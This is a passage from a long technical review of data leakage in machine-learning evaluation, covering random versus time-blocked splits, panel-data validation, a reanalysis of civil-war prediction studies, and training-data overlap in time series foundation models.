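Repeating a random split with different seeds does not reveal temporal leakage. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) evaluates six models of fuel use on a Canadian coast guard ship, with data recorded every second. Training and test scores were close for every model under a random 80:20 split, but diverged sharply for the tree-based ensembles under a chronological 80:20 split. The researchers also drew ten more random splits with different seeds. In data this dense, almost every test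 second has a neighbour in the training set whatever the seed, so agreement among the random splits shows only that the score is stable.

### Windows that cross the boundary

The order in which a researcher prepares the data can also cause leakage, even without shuffling. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) studied this using 1,462 daily mean temperatures and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Each row of data contained a window of temperatures, usually ten days long, and the later temperature that the network had to predict.

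The leaky condition built all the windows from the complete series and then divided them into training and test sets. The clean condition divided the series first and built windows separately inside each part. Both used ten contiguous folds, so the experiment tests the effect of windows that cross a boundary, not the effect of shuffling. Both also let the model train on dates after the test fold.

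With 10-fold cross-validation and a forecast one step ahead, the error with leakage was 3.7% lower than the error without it. The gap grew to 19.3% at two steps and 20.5% at three. With a single chronological split, the gap stayed below 5% in every setting, whether or not there was a separate validation period.

The 20.5% probably reflects more than leakage. A training window contains test values only if it starts inside or just before the test fold and ends after it, and only about a dozen of some 1,300 windows do. So few rows seem unlikely to reduce the error by a fifth. The clean condition also loses the windows at the edges of each fold, so the two conditions are scored on different rows, and some of the clean runs were unstable. At two steps, the standard deviation across the clean runs was 0.47 on a mean error of 2.09, against 0.01 for the leaky runs. Albelali and Ahmed did not set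 aside a later period either, so their experiment shows how much the results of the two procedures differ but not which is closer to the error on new data. Building windows after the split is still a sensible precaution.

### Does the split change which model wins?

A biased error estimate does less harm in choosing a model if it is equally biased for every model. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) tested ten methods for choosing among 50 autoregressive models on 3,111 series. The methods picked the model that later proved best only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. But the model they picked had, on average, an error only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's. Many of the 50 models were evidently about equally good, so the choice of split made little practical difference. The gap in error was considerably larger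 on short series.

Hassanat and Altarawneh found a bigger effect. The models they chose with rolling-origin tests had 14% lower error on later data than those they chose with shuffled cross-validation. The comparison is not quite even, because they considered statistical models and simple rules as well as machine-learning models in the rolling-origin tests, but only machine-learning models in the shuffled procedure.

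The same caveat applies to their most striking result, on five simulated random walks. On all five, the shuffled procedure chose a machine-learning model that did worse on later data than repeating the last value, but repeating the last value was not among its options. The shuffled scores were still misleading, because they were 20% below the errors on later data. The models predicted several steps at once, so neighbouring rows had overlapping targets, which is one of the cases the theorem does not cover.

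### One test period or several

The main objection to time-blocked tests is that their smaller training sets make them too pessimistic, and that relying on a single test period, which may be unusual, makes them too noisy. The Twitter results support the first point. All three time-blocked methods underestimated the classifier's score, and the one that trained on two-thirds of each sample instead of nine-tenths underestimated it the most (−0.031).

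Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026) support the second point in *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*. They fitted two neural networks to weekly groundwater levels at 100 wells in Brandenburg, Germany. Half of the series were stationary. The networks used a year of past weather as input, but no past groundwater levels. They compared blocked 5-fold cross-validation, a repeated holdout with five random forecast dates, and a single test on the last part of the data. They did not test a shuffled split. The table gives the median gap, in metres, between the estimated error and the error on the final 20% of each series, first for the convolutional network and then for the LSTM.

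| Split | Stationary wells | Non-stationary wells |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Single test on the last part | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.08 |

The single test was the least reliable overall. At one well, groundwater was unusually high from 2010 to 2014, which was the single test period, and the LSTM underestimated it. The single test's error estimate differed from the later error by 0.12 metres, compared with 0.06 for repeated holdout and 0.03 for blocked cross-validation. Blocked cross-validation also tested on those years, but only as one fold in five.

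Blocked cross-validation also did at least as well as the repeated holdout on the non-stationary wells, which contradicts the result on the 77 non-stationary series above. The predictors may explain the difference. A model that uses only weather does not have the groundwater levels of neighbouring weeks among its inputs, so later data can help it only by changing the relation it learns between weather and groundwater. Both methods underestimated the error at the wells that were hardest to predict. Since the repeated holdout never trains on later data, those wells probably became harder to predict in the final years.

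The usual reply to the objection is to repeat the time-blocked test from several forecast dates. Cerqueira and colleagues found that this was more accurate than a single test on both stationary and non-stationary series. In Hassanat and Altarawneh's results, rolling-origin scores from up to five forecast dates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.28, compared with 1.46 for the score on one short final stretch, even though the 1.28 includes the bias from selecting the best-scoring model.

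Overlap between the test periods limits the gain from repetition. In the version that Cerqueira and colleagues recommend, each repetition trains on 60% of the series and tests on the next 10%, so all the test periods fall in the last 40%, which has room for only four that do not overlap. Ten repetitions therefore carry roughly as much information as four separate tests, which would at best halve the noise of one test. Repetition also does not correct for the shorter training period, so the error estimate remains somewhat pessimistic.

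With a long series, one test period may be enough. In the solar study, a single chronological test year gave 11.69%, and a rolling-origin evaluation with monthly retraining gave 11.63%. A year of hourly data covers every season and thousands of hours. A series of only 30 yearly observations has no comparable test period, and the noise in any estimate from it may well be larger than the bias from shuffling.

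## Panel data: splitting at random, by unit and by time

In a panel, a model can learn about a test row from the same unit in other years and from other units in the same year. A small worked model shows how much each source is worth. Let the outcome for unit i in year t be

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + sₜ + eᵢₜ,

where aᵢ is a permanent feature of the unit, sₜ is a shock that hits every unit in that year, and eᵢₜ is noise. The three parts are independent, and each has mean zero and variance 1. There are many units and many years, and nobody can predict a year's shock from earlier years.

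Suppose a model predicts the outcome from the unit and the year. Under a random split, the training set contains many other rows from the test row's unit, which the model can use to estimate aᵢ, and many from its year, which it can use to estimate sₜ. Only the noise remains, so the expected squared error is about 1. The model can't estimate aᵢ for the test rows if whole units are held out, or sₜ if later years are held out. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains.

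| What the researcher holds out | What the model cannot know | Expected squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Noise | 1 | 67% |
| Whole units | Noise and unit effect | 2 | 33% |
| Later years | Noise and year shock | 2 | 33% |
| Later years of unseen units | Everything | 3 | 0% |

Forecasts of next year's outcome for the same units have an error of 2, but the random split gives an estimate of 1. The errors for new units and for later years are equal only because the unit effects and year shocks have the same variance. If the year shocks have variance 4 and the unit effects 0.25, holding out units gives an error of 1.25 and holding out later years gives 5. A researcher who wanted forecasts but held out units would then report a quarter of the true error, even though no unit appeared in both training and test data.

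A random split leaks a year's shock only if the model's inputs indicate which year a row comes from. Without a year column or a proxy for one, the model would learn aᵢ but not sₜ, and its error would be 2 under a random split as well. In practice, many columns can be proxies for the year. Wages, for example, tend to rise over time, so a row's wage level roughly indicates its year.

A time-blocked test on a panel also gives a noisier estimate of error than a test with the same number of independent rows. If the test set is a single year, all the units share one shock, sₜ, and the measured error is about 1 + sₜ². That is 1 in a year with no shock and 5 in a year with a shock of 2, no matter how many units there are. With four test years and normally distributed shocks, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around its average of 2.

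### Matching the split to the goal

Cerqua and colleagues (*Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics*, June 2026) argue that the right split depends on which of two goals the predictions serve.

The first is to fill in outcomes for units that have none. For example, a statistical office might collect inflation figures only for larger areas and want estimates for the rest. The researcher should hold out whole units, because the model will be used on units that were not in its training data. Training on other units from the same years is fine, since the office will have those figures when it makes its estimates. In the worked model, the relevant error is the 2 from holding out whole units.

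The second goal is to forecast the same units at later dates. The researcher should then hold out later years, and the relevant error is 2. A random split suits neither goal because it gives an error of 1 in both cases.

Cerqua and colleagues add a third option, which is to hold out units by group. They suggest holding out whole states, because if neighbouring counties resemble each other, a model trained on one has already learned much about the next. They also mention holding out units and later years together, but warn that this can be too strict and give poor predictions. Holding out both is still the right test for a model that must forecast a new firm's sales next year.

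*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, also ties leakage to the intended prediction, so the same training row can be legitimate for one purpose and a leak for another. Its warning signs include a much higher score when splitting by row than by subject, which suggests leakage between units, and a score that falls sharply under a chronological split, which suggests temporal leakage.

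Cerqua and colleagues say economists have been slow to apply these ideas. They cite nine recent studies that use machine learning on panel data for policy purposes. None mentions data leakage by name, and only one describes in detail the steps taken to guard against it.

### An experiment with US counties

To measure the effect, Cerqua and colleagues used records of 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. They predicted each county's income per person and, separately, whether it fell in a given year, which happened in 15% of county-years. The basic predictors covered wages, employment, population and migration in the two previous years. The researchers fitted 480 models, varying the split, the algorithm, the size of the test set, and whether the model also had same-year predictors and past values of the outcome. The algorithms were random forests, XGBoost (a form of gradient-boosted trees),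 and logistic or linear regression. For the time-blocked split, they trained on years up to 2015 and tested on 2016 to 2019.

Random forests predicting whether income would fall had an average AUC of 0.759 with leakage and 0.708 without it. XGBoost models predicting the level of income had a squared error more than 17% lower with leakage. Cerqua and colleagues count a model as leaked if it had a random split, same-year predictors, or both, so these figures do not measure the effect of the split alone.

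The paper's appendix lists the score of every model that predicts whether income falls, and these scores are enough to separate the two causes. Each figure in this table is the average AUC of four random forests.

| Predictors | Time-blocked split | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier years only | 0.708 | 0.731 |
| Earlier years and the same year | 0.735 | 0.812 |

The random split alone adds about 0.02, and same-year predictors alone add about 0.03. Together they add 0.10, twice the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because same-year figures help the model to recognise the year, and the random split lets it learn what happened to incomes in that year. The pattern is similar for XGBoost, where the random split alone adds less than 0.01 but the two together add 0.08.

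The effect of the split also depends on whether the model has past values of the outcome. Random forests with no same-year predictors score 0.708 under both splits when they lack these past values. When the values are added, the score is 0.753 under the random split and 0.709 under the time-blocked one. Past income growth probably helps the model infer which year a row comes from, since growth differs from year to year across the whole country.

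For income levels, the reported mean squared errors of models that had past income are around 0.05 on the logarithm of income. These look like root mean squared errors. County income growth has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so adding average growth to last year's income would give a mean squared error of about 0.003 and a root mean squared error of about 0.057. If they are root mean squared errors, the 17% reduction corresponds to a reduction of about 31% in squared error.

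### The Great Recession

Cerqua and colleagues repeated the experiment for 2009, when incomes fell across much of the country. Random forests had an average AUC of 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without. The leaked average again combines different cases. Random forests averaged 0.75 with a random split and earlier predictors only, 0.85 with a random split and same-year predictors as well, and 0.48 with a time-blocked split and same-year predictors.

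These scores come from different test sets. The time-blocked models were trained on the six earlier years and tested only on 2009. The random split drew its test rows from all seven years, so a model could also raise its AUC by distinguishing 2009 from the calm years.

For example, suppose a panel covers 100 counties over seven years, and incomes fall in 60 counties in 2009 and in ten counties in each of the other years. A model that gives every 2009 row the same high risk and every other row the same low risk has an AUC of 0.72 over the seven years. Within 2009 its AUC is 0.5, because it gives every county the same risk. The gap between 0.75 and 0.44 therefore reflects both leakage and a change in the task. A researcher could separate the two effects by scoring the random-split models on their 2009 test rows alone.

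The clean models' score of 0.442 is below 0.5, so the counties that those forests ranked as riskiest lost income less often in 2009 than the counties they ranked as safest. Patterns from earlier years had partly reversed. Logistic regression with earlier predictors did better, averaging an AUC of 0.62 under the time-blocked split and only 0.53 under the random one. That result deserves little weight, because logistic regression scored no better than guessing when all years were included, and Cerqua and colleagues advise caution about its results.

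They conclude that a model's good performance on data from after a sudden break is suspicious. Nobody could have learned from data up to 2008 how the Great Recession would affect each county, so a small error in 2009 suggests that the model had access to later information.

### Same-year predictors and revised statistics

A time-blocked split does not stop leakage through the predictors. Suppose the forecaster in the worked model also has a column xᵢₜ equal to the year's shock plus independent noise of variance 1, such as the 2014 unemployment rate in a forecast of 2014 income. The column removes half of the uncertainty about the shock, so the error on later years falls from 2 to 1.5. In real use, the 2014 unemployment figure may not be available before the income figure.

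Cerqua and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to use only predictors that are at least one period old or that never change. They also exclude anything calculated from the outcome, such as this year's income level in a prediction of this year's income growth.

The advice simplifies a more exact rule, which is that the forecaster must have had the figure on the forecast date. In some applications, same-period data meet that condition. *Panel Data Nowcasting* (Babii, Ball and colleagues, 2023) estimates firms' price-earnings ratios for the current quarter, a task known as nowcasting. The predictors include daily and monthly series from within the quarter, but each estimate uses only what is available on the day it is made. The estimates improve as more data arrive during the quarter. In other applications, even a lag of one year can be too short. If an agency publishes its 2013 figures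 in late 2014, a forecaster in January 2014 does not have them.

Revisions are harder to spot because the dates in the file look correct. Suppose an agency first reports that a county's income grew by 2% in 2008 and later changes the figure to a fall of 1%. A model that uses the revised figure seems to have predicted trouble, but a forecaster in 2009 would have had only the 2% figure. The usual remedy is to use vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on particular past dates.

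Cerqua and colleagues say revisions do not cause leakage in their data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the income figures, revises them because its methods and classifications improve, not because later years' values feed back into earlier ones. That rules out leakage from later values, but a figure revised in 2015 still contains information that a forecaster in 2009 did not have. This is temporal leakage as defined here, though probably a small amount if the revisions are minor.

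*A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression* (Rosseti, Caravaggio and colleagues, 2026) follows most of this advice. The researchers forecast health spending per person using predictors from one and two years earlier, training on 1997 to 2013 and testing on 2014 to 2019. Their models predicted private spending well but failed on public spending. They accessed the national statistics in June 2025, so the training set includes any revisions made to the earlier years.

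### Cross-validation within a panel

Researchers also split data when they choose a model's settings, and built-in tools often do this badly for panels. Most packages default to random k-fold cross-validation. Some offer a time-ordered version, such as `TimeSeriesSplit` in scikit-learn, but Cerqua and colleagues point out that it suits single series, not panels.

Such a tool splits the data by row order. If the table lists all of county A's years, then all of county B's, the "earlier" rows are other counties over the whole period. The researcher gets a unit-blocked split without realising it, and each year's shock leaks into training. Sorting the table by year helps, but a cut can still fall in the middle of a year, with some counties in training and the rest in the test set. The cut has to be based on the dates themselves. Cerqua and colleagues know of only two packages for panel cross-validation,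 one for R and one for Python, both from 2024.

Babii and colleagues use a different scheme to set how strongly their regression shrinks its coefficients. They resample the data in blocks that respect time and build five folds from firms instead of individual rows. Cerqua and colleagues think this greatly reduces the risk of leakage. It keeps a firm's neighbouring quarters out of training when that firm is tested. But if each fold consists only of whole firms, training still includes other firms' figures for the same quarters, which reflect any shock common to all firms. The risk is lower than if the folds were used to report accuracy, because they serve only to choose the amount of shrinkage. Babii and colleagues also try information criteria, which choose that amount by penalising complexity and need no split.

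Another scheme, by Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2024), leaves a gap between training and test observations, as the purging methods for single series do. Cerqua and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of leave-one-out cross-validation that prevents temporal leakage. In a panel, the gap has to cover every unit. In the worked model, deleting county A's rows for two years on either side of the test row leaves the error at about 1, because the other counties' rows still contain the test year's shock. Deleting the test year for all counties raises the error to 2, the same as the forecaster's.

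If the shocks persist from year to year, the training data have to stop before the test year, because leaving a gap between training and test years is not enough. The same is true of a single random walk.

### Choosing which units to hold out

Units can be similar without being identical, so the researcher has to decide how large a group to hold out. The worked model can represent this similarity with a fourth part, a shock of variance 1 shared by all units in a region in a given year. With many units in each region, a random split still gives an error of 1. Holding out single units gives an error of 2, because the other units in the region reveal the regional shock, and holding out whole regions gives an error of 3.

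Cerqua and colleagues tested this on the county data. All models in the table below use predictors from earlier years, including past values of the outcome. Each AUC is an average over two models, and the last column is the average error in log income over six models.

| Split | AUC, random forest | AUC, XGBoost | Error in log income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.753 | 0.719 | 0.055 |
| By county | 0.746 | 0.696 | 0.055 |
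| By state | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.066 |

Holding out counties makes no difference to the error in log income, presumably because last year's income already captures most of the relevant information about a county. Holding out states raises the error by about 21%. This also removes the test counties' neighbours in the same year from the training data, which suggests that regional shocks account for much of the difference. Cerqua and colleagues call training on such neighbours spatial leakage. In forecasting later years it would be temporal leakage too, since the neighbours' figures for the test year would not exist yet.

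The differences in AUC are less certain. Two random forests with the same county split scored 0.734 and 0.758, a gap of 0.024, as large as several of the differences between splits. The state split also tests on only about a fifth of the states, so its result depends on which states are drawn.

Storms produce stronger common shocks than recessions do. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok, 2026) studies power cuts by county and day on the US East Coast from 2018 to 2023. It includes only the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually many customers without power. A random 80:20 split of the county-day rows therefore puts into the training set about four-fifths of the counties affected on each date.

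With that split, gradient-boosted trees performed strongly. When Essus and colleagues then held out one state at a time and one event at a time, accuracy fell substantially, and the models often failed to beat a simple baseline. Using predictors from a foundation model trained on global weather data gave small, inconsistent improvements and did not solve the problem for new events.

Essus and colleagues also show that the choice of outcome can hide a model's weakness. A model that predicts the number of customers without power can do well by learning how many people live in each county, without learning anything about storms. In the worked model's terms, the unit effects have a very large variance, so R² is high whenever the forecasting model can identify the unit. Essus and colleagues therefore also predict the percentage of customers without power.

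Even their strictest test is easier than real forecasting. When they hold out one event, the model can still train on later ones, so the design is closer to blocked cross-validation than to a rolling-origin evaluation. The predictors also come from a reconstruction of the weather on the day of the event, while an electricity company preparing for a storm would have only a weather forecast.

In some data, keeping related observations together matters more than splitting by date. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts how long lines of computer code survive before programmers remove them. Its concordance, a version of the AUC for predicting the time until an event, is 0.83 when the researchers split lines by file, about 0.75 when they split by commit (a set of changes submitted together), and 0.72 when they train on earlier data and test on later data. Lines from one commit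 tend to survive for similar lengths of time, and one commit often touches many files, so a split by file puts closely related lines in both the training and test sets.

Here, holding out whole commits removes most of the excess, and respecting time order removes a further 0.03. But 0.72 was the best result among five tests at different forecast dates. The lowest was 0.55, and the results varied with which projects happened to be removing code. The paper recommends testing at several dates and reporting the spread. This fits the worked model, where thousands of rows from one year still contain only one draw of that year's shock.

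### Civil war prediction

Research on predicting civil war shows how leakage can affect a whole line of work. Political scientists had long predicted civil wars with logistic regression, using facts about each country and year such as income and population. From 2016, several papers reported that complex models, such as random forests and boosted trees, did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked these claims in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the journal version of their 2022 survey. The journal version lowers the number of papers affected by leakage across all fields from 329 to 294.

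Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between 2016 and May 2021 and found 124. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and used separate training and test data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the text and code of those 12 and found errors in four, all published in leading political science journals. These were the only four of the 12 that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan then corrected the errors and reanalysed the data.

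The table gives the best score of each type of model before and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leak. The scores are AUCs except in the last row, which gives the share of correct predictions.

| Paper | Leak | Best complex model | Best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | Filled in missing training and test values together | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
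| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | Reused the filled-in data | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | Reused the filled-in data | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) | Used predictors that reveal the outcome | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

The leakage in three of the four papers comes from one procedure. In the test data of Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values at all. They filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a method that also used the outcome column. A test row from a peaceful year therefore received values typical of peaceful rows in the training data, and the model could infer the outcome from them.

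Kapoor and Narayanan explain that this favoured random forests because the filled-in values for peaceful years fell within a very narrow range. A random forest can learn that a particular range indicates peace, while a logistic regression can learn only that the risk rises or falls as a variable increases. In a simulation with a single predictor, the random forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more of the values and filled them in with the same method.

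Colaresi and Mahmood's study shows that splitting by date is not enough to prevent leakage. They trained on earlier years and tested on the years after 1988, but they used a table in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values, so the test outcomes had shaped the predictors before the split. After the leak was corrected, both random forests in their comparison did worse than a logistic regression from 2003.

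Wang's paper can be used to compare leakage from filling in missing data with leakage from shuffling. Filling in missing values separately for the training and test data lowered the AUC of AdaBoost, a boosting method, from 0.94 to 0.82, and its lead over the best logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01. This corrected version still used shuffled k-fold cross-validation, so Kapoor and Narayanan repeated it, training on data from before 1988 and testing on later data.

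| Model | Reported | Corrected, shuffled k-fold | Corrected, time-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

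The time-blocked split lowered the scores of the three complex models by another 0.05 or 0.06, which put all three below the best logistic regression. The logistic regressions hardly changed, apart from one that improved. Shuffling had therefore favoured the more flexible models, as the theory of interpolation predicts. It was still a smaller error than using the filled-in data, which had added 0.12 to AdaBoost's score. Some of the drop under the time-blocked split may also come from training on fewer years, and the years after 1988 contain only about 30 outbreaks of war, so differences of this size are uncertain.

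Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had a different problem, leakage through same-year predictors. Their predictors included other researchers' records of whether the country was at war that year, and details that exist only when a war has broken out, such as its estimated length. They also included that year's population and income, which a war can change. The original users of the data had used the previous year's population and income, as did Kapoor and Narayanan in their correction.

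The models in that paper predicted whether a war was under way, not whether one began. Wars often last for years, so predicting that each country will stay as it was the year before is right 97.5% of the time. None of the corrected models beat that rule under either shuffled cross-validation or a time-blocked split. The paper had instead compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

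Kapoor and Narayanan's corrected scores do not settle how well complex models can predict civil war. Their correction to Muchlinski and colleagues still relies on a test set with 95% of its values missing, and they say that removing the leak does not make such a dataset a good test. Nine of the 12 papers also gave no significance test or confidence interval for their comparisons. One of those nine had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for its reported AUC of 0.85.

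Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence does overturn the claim that complex models were much better, since that advantage disappeared in every paper that had reported it. Readers could not have found the errors from the papers' text. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by examining the code and data, which were not fully available for three of the 15 eligible papers.

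## Time series foundation models and overlapping training data

The researchers who predicted civil wars chose their own training data, so others could find the leaks and refit the models. Users of a time series foundation model cannot find and fix leaks this way, because the developer has already trained it on thousands or millions of other series. They can still cut the test series at the forecast date, but that is enough to prevent leakage only for a model fitted to that series alone.

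Suppose a user gives a time series foundation model the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, up to January 2020 and asks for the next three months. The split between input and forecast period is correct, but if the developer trained the model on Germany's DAX index through December 2020, the model has already learned from the COVID-19 crash. The crash affected both indexes, so it is a common shock like the recessions and storms in panel data.

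To use this information, the model has to recognise the period it is forecasting. Its input is often just the recent values of a series, without dates, but these can be enough. If the training data include the DAX over the same months and the S&P 500 has moved much as the DAX did, the model can continue it the way the DAX continued. A model that has memorised the other series perfectly and rescales it can explain at most a share r² of the outcome's variance, where r is the correlation between the two series over the forecast period. That share is about 90% when r is 0.95 and about 40% when r is 0.63.

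### Direct and indirect overlap

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct overlap, where the training data includes the test series itself, from indirect overlap, where it instead includes correlated series covering the same dates.

Direct overlap is temporal leakage only if the training data include the series' test period. Training on a test series up to the forecast date gives a model only data that a forecaster could also have had at the time. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the test period was included, because many developers only summarize their training data.

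In a February 2026 revision, Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 foundation models and found 401 datasets. Only about 24 of these (6%) had not been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. A comparison of all 22 models without direct overlap between training and test data would have to use those 24 or so. Each model was trained on far fewer datasets than the other 94%, but datasets used to test one model are often used to train another. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used to test how well Chronos and TimesFM forecast unseen series.

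Copies are hard to spot because people rescale and rename datasets when they republish them. The "Elecdemand" dataset in one public archive is part of the Australian electricity data divided by 1,000. Different datasets can also look like copies. Two archives have a ride-sharing dataset with the same name and cited source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

Indirect overlap is even harder to rule out. One widely used test set ends with pedestrian counts in Melbourne in April 2020, and a weather dataset for the same city runs to May 2021. The developers of four models use both. Meyer and colleagues present this as a possible leak but do not measure its effect.

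Another approach is to test the model itself for signs of overlap. Low error is weak evidence, because a model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series it has never seen. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model briefly on the suspect dataset. It finds evidence of overlap if the model's error falls quickly while its parameters barely change, and models known not to have seen the data adapt less easily. This method estimates whether a dataset was in the training data, but not how much that improved the model's score.

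### Experiments with correlated series

Two experiments have measured the effect of indirect overlap by training the same kind of model with and without it. The first, by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) and reported by Meyer and colleagues, used data on public transport in Madrid. Both models trained on the bus, road and train series but not the metro series. One model's training data ended where the metro test period began, and the other's continued to the end of that period. The mean absolute error (MAE) on the metro series was 439 without the overlap and 248 with it, a 43% reduction.

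The Madrid data were unusually prone to leakage because nearly all the training series were highly correlated with the metro. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a much weaker leak. They trained a small neural network from scratch to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020, using 484 series, mostly cash withdrawals and tourism figures, along with seven share indices. Six of the indices were foreign and the seventh was the American Dow Jones. The indices ended in December 2019 in the clean version and in December 2020 in the leaky one. The leak came from only these seven series and about 1,600 of the 206,000 training observations.

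Up to May 1, 2020, the MAE averaged about 190 index points with the overlap and 217 without it, a reduction of 12%. The model with the overlap did better in eight of ten runs with different random seeds. The 27-point gap is about three times its standard error across the runs, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. But all ten runs cover the same crash, so we can't tell from them how the gap would vary across shocks.

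After May 1, the two models had almost the same error, 108.7 with the overlap and 108.3 without it. In individual runs, the model with the overlap ranged from 36% better to 61% worse than the one without it. The overlap therefore helped only in the weeks when a shock moved every index together.

Meyer and colleagues chose the overlapping model's settings using index data from the second half of 2020. This is a small flaw in the design, because later information reached the model through its settings as well as its training. The amount of data does not explain the gap, since both versions were trained on four and a half years of index values.

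### Direct overlap in published scores

Evidence on direct overlap comes mostly from benchmarks. One benchmark included three datasets that some of the tested models had already been pretrained on. Meyer and colleagues write that these models' mean squared errors were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models without this advantage. An error cannot be more than 100% lower, so they probably mean that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher, which would make the errors of the models with overlap 32% to 65% lower. On datasets without overlap, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

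The comparison suggests a large effect but cannot isolate it, because both the datasets and the models differ. A cleaner test is to retrain one model without the overlap. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) did this in *GIFT-Eval* with Moirai, a foundation model from Salesforce. They built a benchmark of 23 datasets and a training collection that did not overlap with it. They then trained new versions of Moirai on that collection and compared them with the original, whose training data included some of the benchmark's datasets.

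The table gives results for the largest version of Moirai. Each score is the mean absolute percentage error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. A score of 1 means the model did no better than the naive forecast. Each cell lists the original model's score first, then the retrained model's.

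| Series | Short forecasts | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, every 5 minutes | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| M_DENSE traffic, hourly | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 1.18 | 0.49 / 1.69 |
| SZ_TAXI traffic, every 15 minutes | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 2.14 / 2.24 |
| M_DENSE traffic, daily | 0.67 / 0.63 | – | – |
| Restaurant data, daily | 0.75 / 0.76 | – | – |
| Sales data, daily | 0.53 / 0.52 | – | – |

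The original model did much better on two of the traffic datasets, about the same on restaurants and sales, and slightly worse on daily M_DENSE traffic.

Meyer and colleagues averaged these differences over the three model sizes and report that the original's score was lower by 0.08 on short forecasts, 0.15 on medium ones and 0.29 on long ones. The advantage also grew with model size, from 0.04 for the small version to 0.13 for the middle one and 0.34 for the largest. They conclude that larger models gain more from leakage.

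Their averages cover only the four groups of series that Aksu and colleagues tested at all three lengths. Adding the five groups that have only short forecasts cuts the short-forecast advantage from 0.08 to 0.03. Also, the medium and long results for hourly Seattle traffic are identical to the short and medium results for hourly M_DENSE traffic, presumably because of a copying error. Leaving out the repeated cells changes the averages little, to 0.17 for medium forecasts and 0.30 for long ones.

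The third and more serious weakness is that about 60% of the largest model's remaining advantage comes from two cells, the medium and long forecasts of hourly M_DENSE traffic. The retrained model did worse than the seasonal naive rule on both, scoring 1.18 and 1.69. Its whole training collection was different, so it may have failed on this dataset partly for reasons other than leakage, and those reasons may explain part of the gap.

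It is also unclear how much of the advantage is temporal leakage. Meyer and colleagues describe the original Moirai as having trained on test data. A later paper on the same question describes the overlap as the benchmark's training portions, the earlier 90% of each dataset. If that is right, the original model mainly had more training data from the same series, which a real forecaster could also have had.

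### Rain gauges in the Chronos training files

That later paper is Yang, Sehgal and Bayati's *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026). They looked for test data that they could prove was in a released model's training files, instead of retraining a model. They chose Chronos, Amazon's foundation model, whose training files are public and include daily records from a network of American rain gauges. Neighbouring gauges from the same wider archive are not in the files.

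The test used stretches of 576 days from 2010 to 2014. The model receives the first 512 days and forecasts the other 64. For 299 of 300 stretches from gauges in the training data, every daily value matched the Chronos files, and the test excluded the other stretch. It compared the 299 matching stretches with 300 from neighbouring gauges over the same years. The typical neighbour was 39 km from a gauge in the training data.

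Chronos converts the values of a series into tokens, as a language model does with text, and predicts the next token. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what actually happened. If training on a gauge's record helped, the loss should be lower for gauges in the training data, but it was about 3% to 4% higher for them in all four sizes of the model.

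The higher loss probably comes from differences between the gauges. Records in the training data had more rain to predict relative to their usual day-to-day changes. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference fell to about 2%, and its 95% interval included zero. The largest advantage from leakage within the interval was 4.8% to 5.2% of the loss, depending on the model's size. Accounting for nearby gauges recording the same storms raises this limit to between 5.2% and 5.7%.

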